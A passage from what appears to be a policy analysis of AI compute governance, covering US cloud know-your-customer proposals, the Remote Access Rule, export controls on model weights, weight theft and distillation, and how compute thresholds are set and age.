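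Providers could be exempted from the identity checks if they showed that they had a good programme against abuse, but they still had to report training runs. A provider had to do so when it had "knowledge" of a deal with a foreign person that could lead to training a large model useful for cyberattacks. It then had 15 days to report the customer's identity, the expected number of operations, the start and finish dates and the type of chip. It also had to report any theft of the customer's model weights in the past four years and describe how the customer protected them. Allison and Triolo observe that a provider would have had to get much of this information from the customer.

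A deal to train a small model for a foreign client also became reportable if the plans later grew and the provider had reason to believe that the model would qualify. Computing credits given to a foreign start-up as an investment could be reportable too.

The proposal left the size of model that would trigger reporting to later "interpretive rules". CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group in Washington, noted in its comments that the Department had not yet issued them. Cloud companies were therefore commenting without knowing the threshold, although the proposal already included a deadline and criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

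Foreign resellers had to run the same identity checks. The American provider had to collect their annual certifications and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings. Resellers also had to report large training runs to the provider, which would pass the reports on to Commerce. A reseller had 15 days to report a deal after learning of it, but the provider's 30-day reporting deadline ran from the deal itself, so the provider could miss its deadline before the reseller learned of the deal.

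AGORA still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports. The revocation left his own 2021 order in place, so the Department could still finalize the identity-check requirement. For now, American cloud companies appear to have no general federal duty to report a foreign customer's training run.

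The 2024 proposal would also have covered foreign customers of data centres inside the United States, which the Remote Access Rule leaves out.

### Who must ask whom under the Remote Access Rule

Under the Remote Access Rule, before shipping listed chips to a foreign data centre, the seller is expected to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to show it to BIS. According to National Law Review, the checks must cover whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. BIS added the ownership question to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

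Suppose a server maker has an order for 1,000 H100s from an operator in Warsaw with forty customers. The operator refuses to discuss its customers because its contracts promise confidentiality. Under the rule, that refusal is a red flag, and BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the red flag before shipping. Because that knowledge triggers the licence requirement, the seller must get an answer, find other evidence or apply to BIS for a licence. The same applies if the operator is willing to answer but has never checked its customers.

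The presumption changes the seller's incentives much as the transistor test changes a foundry's. But it only addresses missing answers, not false ones. An operator that leaves one customer off a plausible list may pass more easily than one that admits it is unsure about two.

Holland & Knight describes the seller's duty as an affirmative obligation to obtain the information, while National Law Review presents it as the way for a seller to show that it lacked knowledge. The difference matters if a seller asks nothing and the data centre turns out to have no Chinese customers, though few sellers are likely to test this. The seller would still have broken the rule on the first reading, but on the second it would only have taken a risk.

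The licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the seller's questions also cover control by *persons located in* a restricted country. The headquarters test would leave out a Singapore company that has no parent but whose controlling shareholder lives in Shenzhen. Holland & Knight think BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control, and Jones Day describe the rule as covering companies that individuals in China own or control. A cautious operator will count the Singapore company, but BIS should say whether the rule requires this.

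A chip seller also has much less leverage after delivery, because it cannot switch off a server it has already sold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends contracts that ban use by restricted-country companies and resale to them, with rights to audit, suspend and terminate. These terms give an operator grounds to inspect a reseller's records later, but they are less useful to a chip seller. Katten also advises operators to track computing power by customer group across linked sites.

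### Landlords, resellers and go-betweens

The company that runs a data centre often doesn't own the chips or know who rents them, although the chain is based on the assumption that it does. In a colocation site, a landlord supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. The landlord can see that a tenant draws a megawatt but may not know whether the racks hold H100s or who uses them.

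In one example from the 2024 proposal, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in another company's building. The company doing the training must report, but the landlord need not. According to WilmerHale, the Remote Access Rule also puts the duty on whoever possesses or is responsible for the hardware, so the tenant is the natural party to question. A seller that questions the landlord instead may get no useful answer. If a leasing company buys the servers and leases them to the tenant, the seller's direct customer is a finance company that has no dealings with cloud users.

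Resellers are a harder problem because they can hide a customer without anyone lying. If an operator rents 3,000 H100s to a Singapore reseller with 200 clients, the operator's billing system shows one large Singapore customer. The new control covers indirect access, so the operator has to ask the reseller about its clients, some of which may also be resellers. Katten lists an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" among the things that can create a licence requirement even in an allied country.

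A company that passes on a trained model instead of computing power is the hardest case to catch. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) classes this as indirect access. For example, a consultancy in Dubai could rent chips in its own name, train a model for a client in Shanghai and send the client the finished model. The cloud operator would see a real company training a model and paying its bills. The operator could ask the consultancy to state in writing who the model is for, but it couldn't use its own records to check the answer.

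### Thresholds that bind the developer

Some laws require the developer, rather than the supplier, to report. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but unless the Commission agrees, it must evaluate the model, manage its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

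California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, but not to give notice when they start a training run.

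With H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, and 10^26 takes about 70 million. The developer can calculate its total far more accurately than any supplier, include work done at several cloud companies and in its own data centers, and say what the model is for. These are good reasons to make the developer the main reporter. But a developer may prefer not to report, and one outside Europe and the United States may ignore laws that it doesn't expect anyone to enforce against it.

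A supplier's report provides a second record of the same run, from a company with less reason to hide it. It is most useful for finding a developer that has filed nothing. If a cloud company has billed a customer for 30 million H100-hours and no regulator has heard of that customer, a regulator should ask why. Small understatements are much harder to catch this way, because a developer that declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP and was billed for 5.76 million H100-hours could be telling the truth or be well over the EU threshold. Even a developer billed for 30 million hours might answer that it spent most of them running models for users, and the regulator would then need the developer's logs.

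Allison and Triolo suggest a lighter role for cloud providers. Developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other, and the provider would confirm only that the developer had filed its notice. This would require an agreement between governments, and it leaves open how to treat developers from countries outside that agreement. But the provider would only have to confirm something it can establish, and the details of the run would stay between the developer and its government.

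### Privacy, trade secrets and competitors

Much of the opposition to the 2024 proposal concerned the amount of data. Microsoft objected to "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). That criticism seems fair, since a student in Nairobi renting one small server would have given the same identifying information as a company training a large model. Egan and Heim's threshold avoids most of this data collection because the provider already has the usage totals and would investigate only its largest customers.

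The proposal also drew a legal objection under the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law. The Act stops providers of remote computing from giving customer records to the government without legal process, unless an exception applies. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, argued that the names, addresses and payment details in a training report were such records and that no exception applied. CDT pointed out that the Act's definition of a remote computing service closely resembles the proposal's definition of a cloud provider. The Act does allow disclosure with the customer's consent, so providers could have made consent a condition of service. Congress could settle the matter more cleanly by writing a narrow exception for very large training runs.

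The Remote Access Rule may avoid that problem, because the information goes from a foreign data centre to a private seller. But a European operator has to consider European privacy law, which protects the names of individual owners. Under that law, an American regulation does not count as a legal obligation to disclose the names, so the operator would need another lawful ground. It could give the seller a summary of its checks and keep the owners' names for an auditor, if BIS accepted that.

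Companies also worry about what a report would reveal to competitors. A competitor could use the size and dates of a training run to estimate when a new model will appear, and the largest cloud companies develop their own models. Under the Remote Access Rule, a chip seller may learn who its customers' customers are, which would help it sell to them directly. Providers already hold sensitive information about rivals that rent from them, but collecting it in one compliance file makes it easier to misuse. A rule could limit who may read the file, as the 2024 proposal did for identity records, or let an independent firm do the screening and give the seller only the result.

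Governments outside the United States have a different complaint. Allison and Triolo cite a group of French experts who warned President Macron that the American plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". At the time, three American companies had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure. A French developer might reasonably object to an American company reporting its plans to the US government, even if it were willing to share them with the French government. Defenders usually reply that the rules would affect only a few very large developers, which are the companies European governments most want to protect.

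### How well rented computing can carry a trigger

Rented computing is the most measurable trigger, provided that the rule counts chip-hours. Training FLOP is a poor unit for a provider's report because estimates based on the same bill can differ by a factor of five. It works better as a threshold for developers.

A cloud provider can easily detect a customer that uses thousands of linked chips for weeks, but not one that spreads its work over several companies. The provider can also cut off service in the middle of a run, so a report before or during training is far more useful than one afterward.

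The number of suppliers depends on the threshold. Relatively few companies can rent out 4,000 closely linked H100s for two months, and a regulator could deal with each of them. Hundreds could probably supply the 758 H100s needed to cross the Remote Access Rule's threshold. A customer who is refused could also turn to Chinese cloud companies, which will not report to the US government.

A cloud provider does better than a foundry or a chip seller on the last test, seeing the final user, but only when it deals with that user directly. If a reseller or consultancy sits between them, the provider has to rely on someone else's statement instead of its own records. A rule that relies on providers should therefore require resellers above a certain size to report their own largest customers, measured in chip-hours, to the same authority. The 2024 proposal came close to this by routing resellers'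 reports through the American provider, but it would have applied only to foreign training runs and never specified how large a run had to be.

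## Model weights as a listed item

Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, but sixteen H100s have enough memory to run a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Their aggregate TPP is about 2% of the Remote Access Rule's 12 million threshold. Limits on chips therefore do little to stop someone who has obtained a model's weights from running it. In January 2025, BIS tried to address this by adding model weights to the Commerce Control List.

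### Entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set worldwide quantity limits on chips and added a new entry, 4E091, for model weights. The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published them. The count included fine-tuning and other later training, but not collecting and sorting the data. At the usual six operations per weight per token, a model with 500 billion weights reaches 10^26 after about 33 trillion tokens.

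Exporters needed a licence to send listed model weights to any country. Under an exception, companies based in the United States or 18 favoured countries could store the weights without a licence almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if they met set security conditions. BIS would review most other licence applications with a presumption of denial. A university in Zurich that wanted to study a closed model on its own machines would have faced that presumption, because Switzerland was not among the 18. Using a model over a network needed no new licence.

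The entry also covered weights trained abroad on listed chips, such as those a Paris company trained on its own H100s. If a cloud provider helped to train a listed model for a customer whose parent company was outside the favoured countries, the provider was expected to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

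### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and a moving line

A developer could build on a published model without a licence if the extra training stayed within an allowance. The allowance is 2 × 10^25 operations in the rule's preamble but 2.5 × 10^25 in the list entry. The entry's figure is probably the intended one, because it is 25% of 10^26 and the alternative limit was also 25% of a threshold, which BIS expected to rise.

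The entry also required a developer to count the operations that generated its training data if more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model. If that model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. A small model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations on the answers of a closed model that took 9 × 10^25 would have counted as 1.1 × 10^26 and needed a licence. This stopped developers from moving a large model's abilities into a small, unlisted one. However, a developer that trains on a competitor's answers rarely knows how many operations the competitor used.

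BIS meant the threshold to rise with the best open model. The entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on common benchmarks using the most efficient published methods. If that took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would come off the list, and the fine-tuning allowance would rise to 7.5 × 10^25. Later improvements in algorithms were not supposed to lower the threshold again.

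The entry did not quite match the preamble's promise to exempt closed models less *powerful* than the best open one. Even if efficient methods could match the best open model with 5 × 10^25 operations, a less efficient company that used 2 × 10^26 to train a weaker closed model would still have needed a licence. Efficient open developers such as DeepSeek could make the control pointless without moving the threshold.

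### Why BIS listed weights

BIS argued that the other parts of a model are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips. Someone who has the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily. A single leak could be permanent, because anyone who has the file can copy it and send it around the world.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already stored worldwide and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve little. Officials expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier. They called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said they would consider better measures.

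They knew of no open model above the threshold at the time. They also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for now, partly because small research groups use them to study safety and small companies adapt them for tasks such as translation.

### What the removal leaves in place

BIS told its officials on 13 May 2025 not to enforce the AI diffusion rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Holland & Knight reports that the Remote Access Rule formally removed entry 4E091 in November 2026, along with the provision on weights trained abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips. The H200 rule's certification about transfers of weights also remains.

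The Remote Access Rule deals with models only through the chips that train or run them. Its preamble also covers customers that train models for restricted-country companies or provide models to them, and the passage that Holland & Knight quotes sets no minimum model size and makes no exception for published weights. BIS should say whether a Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt and publishes a model has "provided" it to a company in Shanghai that downloads it, because every open developer has users it doesn't know.

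Training inside the United States is a larger gap. According to National Law Review, the rule's text does not cover it. Under 4E091, a cloud company in Virginia training a listed model for a Chinese client would have had to ask where the weights were going. Now the company could apparently train the model and send the weights to Shanghai without triggering either control, although rules on military users and blacklisted companies might still apply.

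### Control by letter

BIS can also restrict a model without listing it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, whom 4E091 had exempted. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

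The Department exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for one of the models on 26 June and withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The head of BIS later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

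The legal basis is doubtful. The order treated access over a network as an export, but BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat access to cloud software as one. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS authority over such access, which suggests that BIS may not have it now. The House has passed the bill, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

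A letter works quickly and avoids the problem of measuring capability by training compute. But other developers can't tell whether they will receive one for their next model. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish technical criteria under 0Y521, a temporary category for items BIS has not yet classified.

### Two terabytes among ordinary traffic

The size of a weights file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used for each. For a model with a trillion weights:

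| Precision | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 8-bit | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 4-bit | 0.5 TB | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |

Whether anyone would notice such a transfer depends on how much other data the site sends. A general cloud company would probably miss it, since 300 people watching high-resolution films for an hour receive about two terabytes. The transfer would stand out more at a site that sends only text. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a site that sends ten million answers a day sends about 30 gigabytes. The 16-bit file would equal more than two months of that traffic.

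A developer can use this difference to protect its weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold them. With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 20 days to send out the 16-bit file, or five days for a 4-bit version that works nearly as well. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the file out on a drive.

An inspector can discover that an H100 has been stolen by counting chips, but copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Developers also make many copies themselves. At 16 chips per copy, a cluster of 10,000 H100s running the trillion-weight model holds about 600 copies.

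### Copying through the answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the file, through distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. It said it was highly confident that it had identified the developers correctly, citing internet addresses and other account data. Anthropic competes with these companies and outsiders can't examine its records, so its account is good evidence that large-scale copying happens but weaker evidence of who did it or how much they gained.

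Entry 4E091 would probably not have covered this copying. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, far below the 10% at which the synthetic-data rule began to apply. Yet a small amount of well-chosen data can teach a model a lot. The developer whose model is being copied is best placed to notice, because it can see which accounts send unusually many similar questions.

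### Events that could trigger a report

A government could attach a duty to particular events, such as placing weights in a foreign data centre, instead of to the file itself. The developer would know about the placement because its engineers install the model, but a host that rents out bare machines might not. Developers update their models often and run many copies, so a report for each new model at each site would be more practical than one for every copy.

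*A licence to host* lets a cloud company run a developer's model and sell access to it. It is easier to check because both companies have a contract naming the model and where it will run. Each could report separately, and a regulator could compare the two reports. The contract could also require security measures before delivery, much as nuclear suppliers obtain assurances before they deliver. Such measures would not stop every leak. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its models, which Mistral had marked so that it could recognise a copy.

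Anyone can see when model weights are published, but by then it is too late to recall them. A useful reporting duty would have to apply before release, say 30 days ahead, when only the developer would know that a report was due. In the United States, the duty would probably also face a free-speech challenge.

*A large outbound transfer* would be visible to the network operator, though encryption would hide its contents. If the law required every cloud company to report such transfers, they would file huge numbers of reports about backups and video. It makes more sense to use large transfers as an alarm inside the developer's secure systems, with a duty to report any that nobody can explain.

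If anyone discovers a theft of model weights, it will most likely be the developer, which has a reason to keep quiet because the news could upset customers and investors. California's law requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or injury, and by then the thief may have had them for months. A duty to report any confirmed theft within a few days would place little burden on honest developers and give officials a chance to warn others.

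### The case for and against listing weights

The best argument for listing weights is that they contain the model's capabilities. Someone who obtains the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations avoids the chip controls, the foundry checks and 70 million chip-hours of cloud rental. At $2 an hour, that rental would cost $140 million, while a drive large enough to hold the weights costs a few hundred dollars. Listing weights also gives the government grounds to demand security before a developer stores them abroad.

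Open models weaken the argument for controlling closed model weights, because nobody needs to steal a closed model if a published one is nearly as good. Under 4E091, a company needed a licence to send weights to one laboratory in Zurich, but not to publish them for the whole world. BIS had reasons for exempting published weights, but the exemption made the control depend on developers choosing not to publish. Licensing can also hinder research, since outside scientists sometimes need the weights to find out how a model works or how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

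Requiring a licence for the weights file alone seems hard to justify, because it burdens companies that apply and does little to stop thieves, who would not apply. The security conditions in 4E091 were more valuable, and a government could attach them to hosting agreements without requiring a licence for every transfer.

### How weights fare on the five tests

The main weakness of model weights as a listed item is that their transfer and use are hard to detect. Someone can copy them out in minutes, leaving the original in place, and run the copy privately on a few servers.

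4E091 set its threshold by total training compute, which depends on both the number of weights and the amount of training data. An inspector can count the weights in a file, but only the developer's records show how much data was used.

A developer can withhold weights as long as it has the only copies. It can also cut off network access to a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it cannot take back a copy of the weights that someone else already has.

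Few companies train closed models of this size, so a regulator could deal with each of them. But a buyer who is refused closed weights may find an open model good enough, and suppliers of closed weights cannot prevent that.

A developer that runs its own model can see which accounts use it, but not always the final users behind them. If another company hosts the model, the developer has to rely on that company's records. The developer is usually also the gatekeeper, so when it moves weights to its own foreign data centre, it reports only on itself. Under a hosting agreement, the host can also report the transfer.

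## Choosing the number and keeping it current

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans, would allow no one to keep more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s are enough to run a model with a trillion weights. The Remote Access Rule's threshold is 47 times as high, and President Biden's 2023 reporting threshold was several thousand times as high. The thresholds differ so much partly because they were meant to catch different things, and partly because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous.

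### Lines from 16 chips to 760,000

The MIRI draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because they think a threshold set too high could do far more harm than one set too low.

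Their chip limit of sixteen H100s amounts to two ordinary servers, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, two unmonitored servers would pass 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, in about 18 days. They would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban. The limit is therefore much better at preventing banned training runs than unapproved ones.

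The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set quotas, which Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares to the Allies' rationing system in the First World War. Close US allies had almost unrestricted access and arms-embargoed countries had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each had a national limit. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, a repost of a Tom's Hardware article, puts that limit at 50,000 chips, or 100,000 if the government reached an agreement with Washington. A company that met BIS's security requirements could get up to 320,000 H100s, over six times the basic limit shared by all the unvetted companies in its country.

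A separate exception covered small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. According to a note on JD Supra, the buyer had to sign a certification and tell BIS when it reached the yearly maximum. BIS also had to receive notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 202 H100s. The White House said small orders would not count against the national limit. Thirty companies in one country could therefore have bought 51,000 H100s a year, as many as the national limit allowed. BIS never enforced the rule, so it is unknown whether buyers would have done this. According to National Law Review, the Remote Access Rule removed the country tiers and the small-order exception.

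In March 2026 Bloomberg reported on a draft rule that would have brought back quantity tiers, this time for every country. As TrendForce summarises it, shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a fairly quick review. Larger shipments would have needed authorisation before the exporter could apply for a licence, including shipments to 18 allied nations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. If one company would own more than 200,000 of the chips in one country, the host government would have had to take part, give strict security commitments and make "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March without explanation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

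A GB300 counts as 2.5 or 3.8 H100s, depending on the measure. According to Nvidia's published figures, it performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 2.5 times as many as the H100, and about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. TPP multiplies each rate by its bit length and takes the highest result, which for the GB300 is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, or 3.8 times the H100's TPP. The table uses TPP and gives the 16-bit figure in brackets.

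| Line | What it adds up | H100-equivalents | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | Chips kept together outside monitored facilities | 16 | Any cluster that could help with a banned run |
| AI Diffusion Rule, notice | One shipment | 202 | Larger deliveries under the small-order exception |
| Remote Access Rule | Access for restricted-country companies | 758 | Remote training and running of advanced models |
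| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders | One buyer's purchases in a year | 1,700 | Buyers with more than modest needs |
| March 2026 draft, lower tier | One shipment | 3,800 (2,500) | Medium-sized and large installations |
| AI Diffusion Rule, national limit | Sales to unvetted buyers in a country | 50,000 or 100,000 | Build-up of capacity outside allied countries |
| Executive order of 2023 | One cluster | 50,500 to 101,000 | Clusters able to train the largest models |
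| AI Diffusion Rule, vetted company | Its chips in one country | 320,000 | Very large sites, even with good security |
| March 2026 draft, upper tier | One company's chips in one country | 760,000 (500,000) | Projects big enough for talks between governments |

The second column matters as much as the third. A threshold of 1,000 chips per shipment would not stop a company from placing 200 orders of that size, whereas the draft's upper tier counted everything the company owned in the country.

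Proposals for training thresholds vary even more. Scholefield and colleagues list treaty proposals with thresholds ranging from 10^21 FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10^25 FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs 10^21 FLOP in about a month. At $2 an hour, that costs about $1,400, which a student could afford. At the same rate, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million.

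### Missed cases and needless reports

A high line misses cases, and a low one generates reports about harmless activity. Suppose 1,000 foreign data centres rent chips to restricted-country companies, and officials with perfect information would want to intervene at 40 of them:

| H100-equivalents rented to such companies | Data centres | Cases worth catching |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 750 | 800 | 8 |
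| 750 to 5,000 | 150 | 12 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 45 | 15 |
| Over 50,000 | 5 | 5 |

The figures are hypothetical, though small sites very likely outnumber large ones in reality too. Lowering the threshold from 5,000 to 750 would increase the number of reports from 50 to 200 and the number of cases caught from 20 to 32, out of 40. Of the 150 additional reports, 138 would be about sites that pose no problem.

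Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the rule requires. If each report costs the operator and the government a combined $20,000, the extra 150 reports cost $3 million, or $250,000 for each additional case. That seems cheap if the cases involve weapons research. If the operator must instead obtain a licence, and 750 H100s stand idle for 90 days while it waits, the lost rent at $2 an hour each is about $3.2 million. Over 138 harmless sites, that comes to nearly $450 million, or about $37 million for each additional case. Operators could often rent the chips to someone else in the meantime, so this is close to a worst case. Still, a threshold that is sensible for a notice can be much too low for a licence, and the Remote Access Rule sets its licence threshold at 758.

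The example also assumes that officials read every report carefully. If they have time for only 50 a year and pick them at random from the 200, they can expect to find 8 cases, compared with 20 under the higher threshold. If they started with the largest sites instead, they would find the same 20 cases and still have the smaller sites on file.

Evasion complicates the choice of threshold because customers who know the number can split their purchases across accounts to stay below it. A customer that wants 20,000 chips could use four accounts if the threshold were 5,000, but would need 27 if it were 750. Running 27 shell companies is harder than running four, and mistakes are more likely. This is a good argument for a low threshold, provided that somebody compares the accounts.

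A threshold can also be too low for a government to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls the point where this happens the "enforcement breaking point" and argues that governments first lose the ability to find hidden sites. It cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If all of them were as fast as an H100, they could form at most 200 clusters of 101,000, about 26,600 clusters of 758, or more than 1.2 million clusters of 16. The real numbers would be lower because many chips are in very large sites. Still, a regulator could have known every owner by name under the Biden threshold, which would be impossible under the treaty draft's.

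Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips and watching declared ones would still be workable with a low threshold, because inspectors can follow each chip individually. A threshold of 16 therefore depends on governments getting nearly every chip into the system at the start.

### One line or several

A single threshold imposes the same duty on every site above it. With tiers, a government can require a short notice at the lowest threshold, a detailed report at the next and an inspection at the highest. The chemical weapons treaty similarly separates declarations from inspections. In the example, thresholds of 750, 5,000 and 50,000 would produce 200 notices, 50 detailed reports and 5 inspections. If a notice cost $2,000, a report $20,000 and an inspection $200,000, the total would be $2.4 million, compared with $40 million for inspecting all 200 sites.

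The notices are useful even if nobody acts on them at first. If a site's notices show 800 chips in January, 2,000 in April and 4,500 in July, officials can prepare for the next tier before the site reaches it. They can also see when several sites with just under 5,000 chips have the same owner.

The withdrawn draft of March 2026 had some of this structure. 3DTested's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* describes the middle tier as adding disclosure of business activities and possible on-site inspections by US authorities. Those duties follow from the risk that chips will end up with the wrong users, but the top tier's investment requirement does not. France paying for a data centre in Ohio would not make a French company with 250,000 GB300s any less likely to let the wrong users access its computing power. Once a threshold also determines who has to invest,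 governments will bargain over the number for reasons unrelated to security.

Some treaty proposals use the top tier for a ban or a monopoly. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Tolga Bilge in which only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the lower threshold would determine who may build advanced models at all, setting it wrongly would be much more serious than misplacing a threshold that only triggers a reporting requirement.

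Each extra tier adds a threshold that suppliers have to apply and evaders can stay below. Two or three tiers are probably enough. More would help only if the duties at each tier differed meaningfully.

### How a fixed number ages

As chips get faster, fewer are needed to reach a fixed threshold. The Remote Access Rule's threshold of 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s but only about 200 GB300s. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so three racks would exceed it. More companies can now afford that much computing power than when BIS wrote the rule, and fewer people need to know about it.

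A threshold set as a number of chips becomes looser as chips get faster. If Nvidia replaced the GB300 with a chip twice as fast, a limit of 1,000 chips would let a buyer have twice the computing power. The March draft apparently avoided this, since Fudan University describes the draft's lowest tier as covering GB300s "or chips with equivalent computing capacity".

Better training methods also change what a threshold means. If they cut the computation needed to reach a given capability to a third each year, each chip can do the work of 27 after three years. If they cut it to a sixth each year, the factor is 216. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP on 758 H100s takes just over a year. Three years later, the same customer could train an equally capable model on those chips in about 14 days at the slower rate of improvement, or in under two days at the faster one.

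The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of a little under three each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of about 6 at the slow end of that range and nearly 150 at the fast end.

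Later work has not settled the matter. A 2025 Epoch AI study that combined many benchmarks found faster progress than the earlier estimate. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that most of the gain since 2012 came from innovations that help large models much more than small ones. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, a rate measured on the largest models overstates how quickly a customer with a few hundred chips is catching up. Sixfold progress a year would then be a cautiously high assumption for a small cluster, though a regulator might still want to plan for it.

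The largest training runs are doubling in size about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is a 64-fold increase over three years, so a fixed training threshold catches more and more models. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise that threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

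These two trends call for opposite corrections. After three years, a regulator that wanted to keep supervising only the leading developers would have to raise a 10^25 threshold to about 6.4 × 10^26. To keep catching models with a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, it would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10^23, assuming threefold gains each year. The two new thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,700. People often can't agree on whether a threshold is "out of date" because they have different purposes in mind, and they have no way to settle the disagreement if the law doesn't state its purpose.

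### Compute as a stand-in for ability

Thresholds set in FLOP or TPP are based on the assumption that more computing power makes a model more capable and potentially more dangerous. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), objected that this link is too weak and changes too fast. Scholefield and colleagues report her point that "scaling laws", the formulas that relate computing power to performance, are only patterns observed so far.

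DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best American models in mathematics, but Scher and colleagues estimate that its training used only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the EU threshold, so the law would not have presumed that R1 posed a systemic risk, but it is four times the level above which the draft treaty would ban training altogether.

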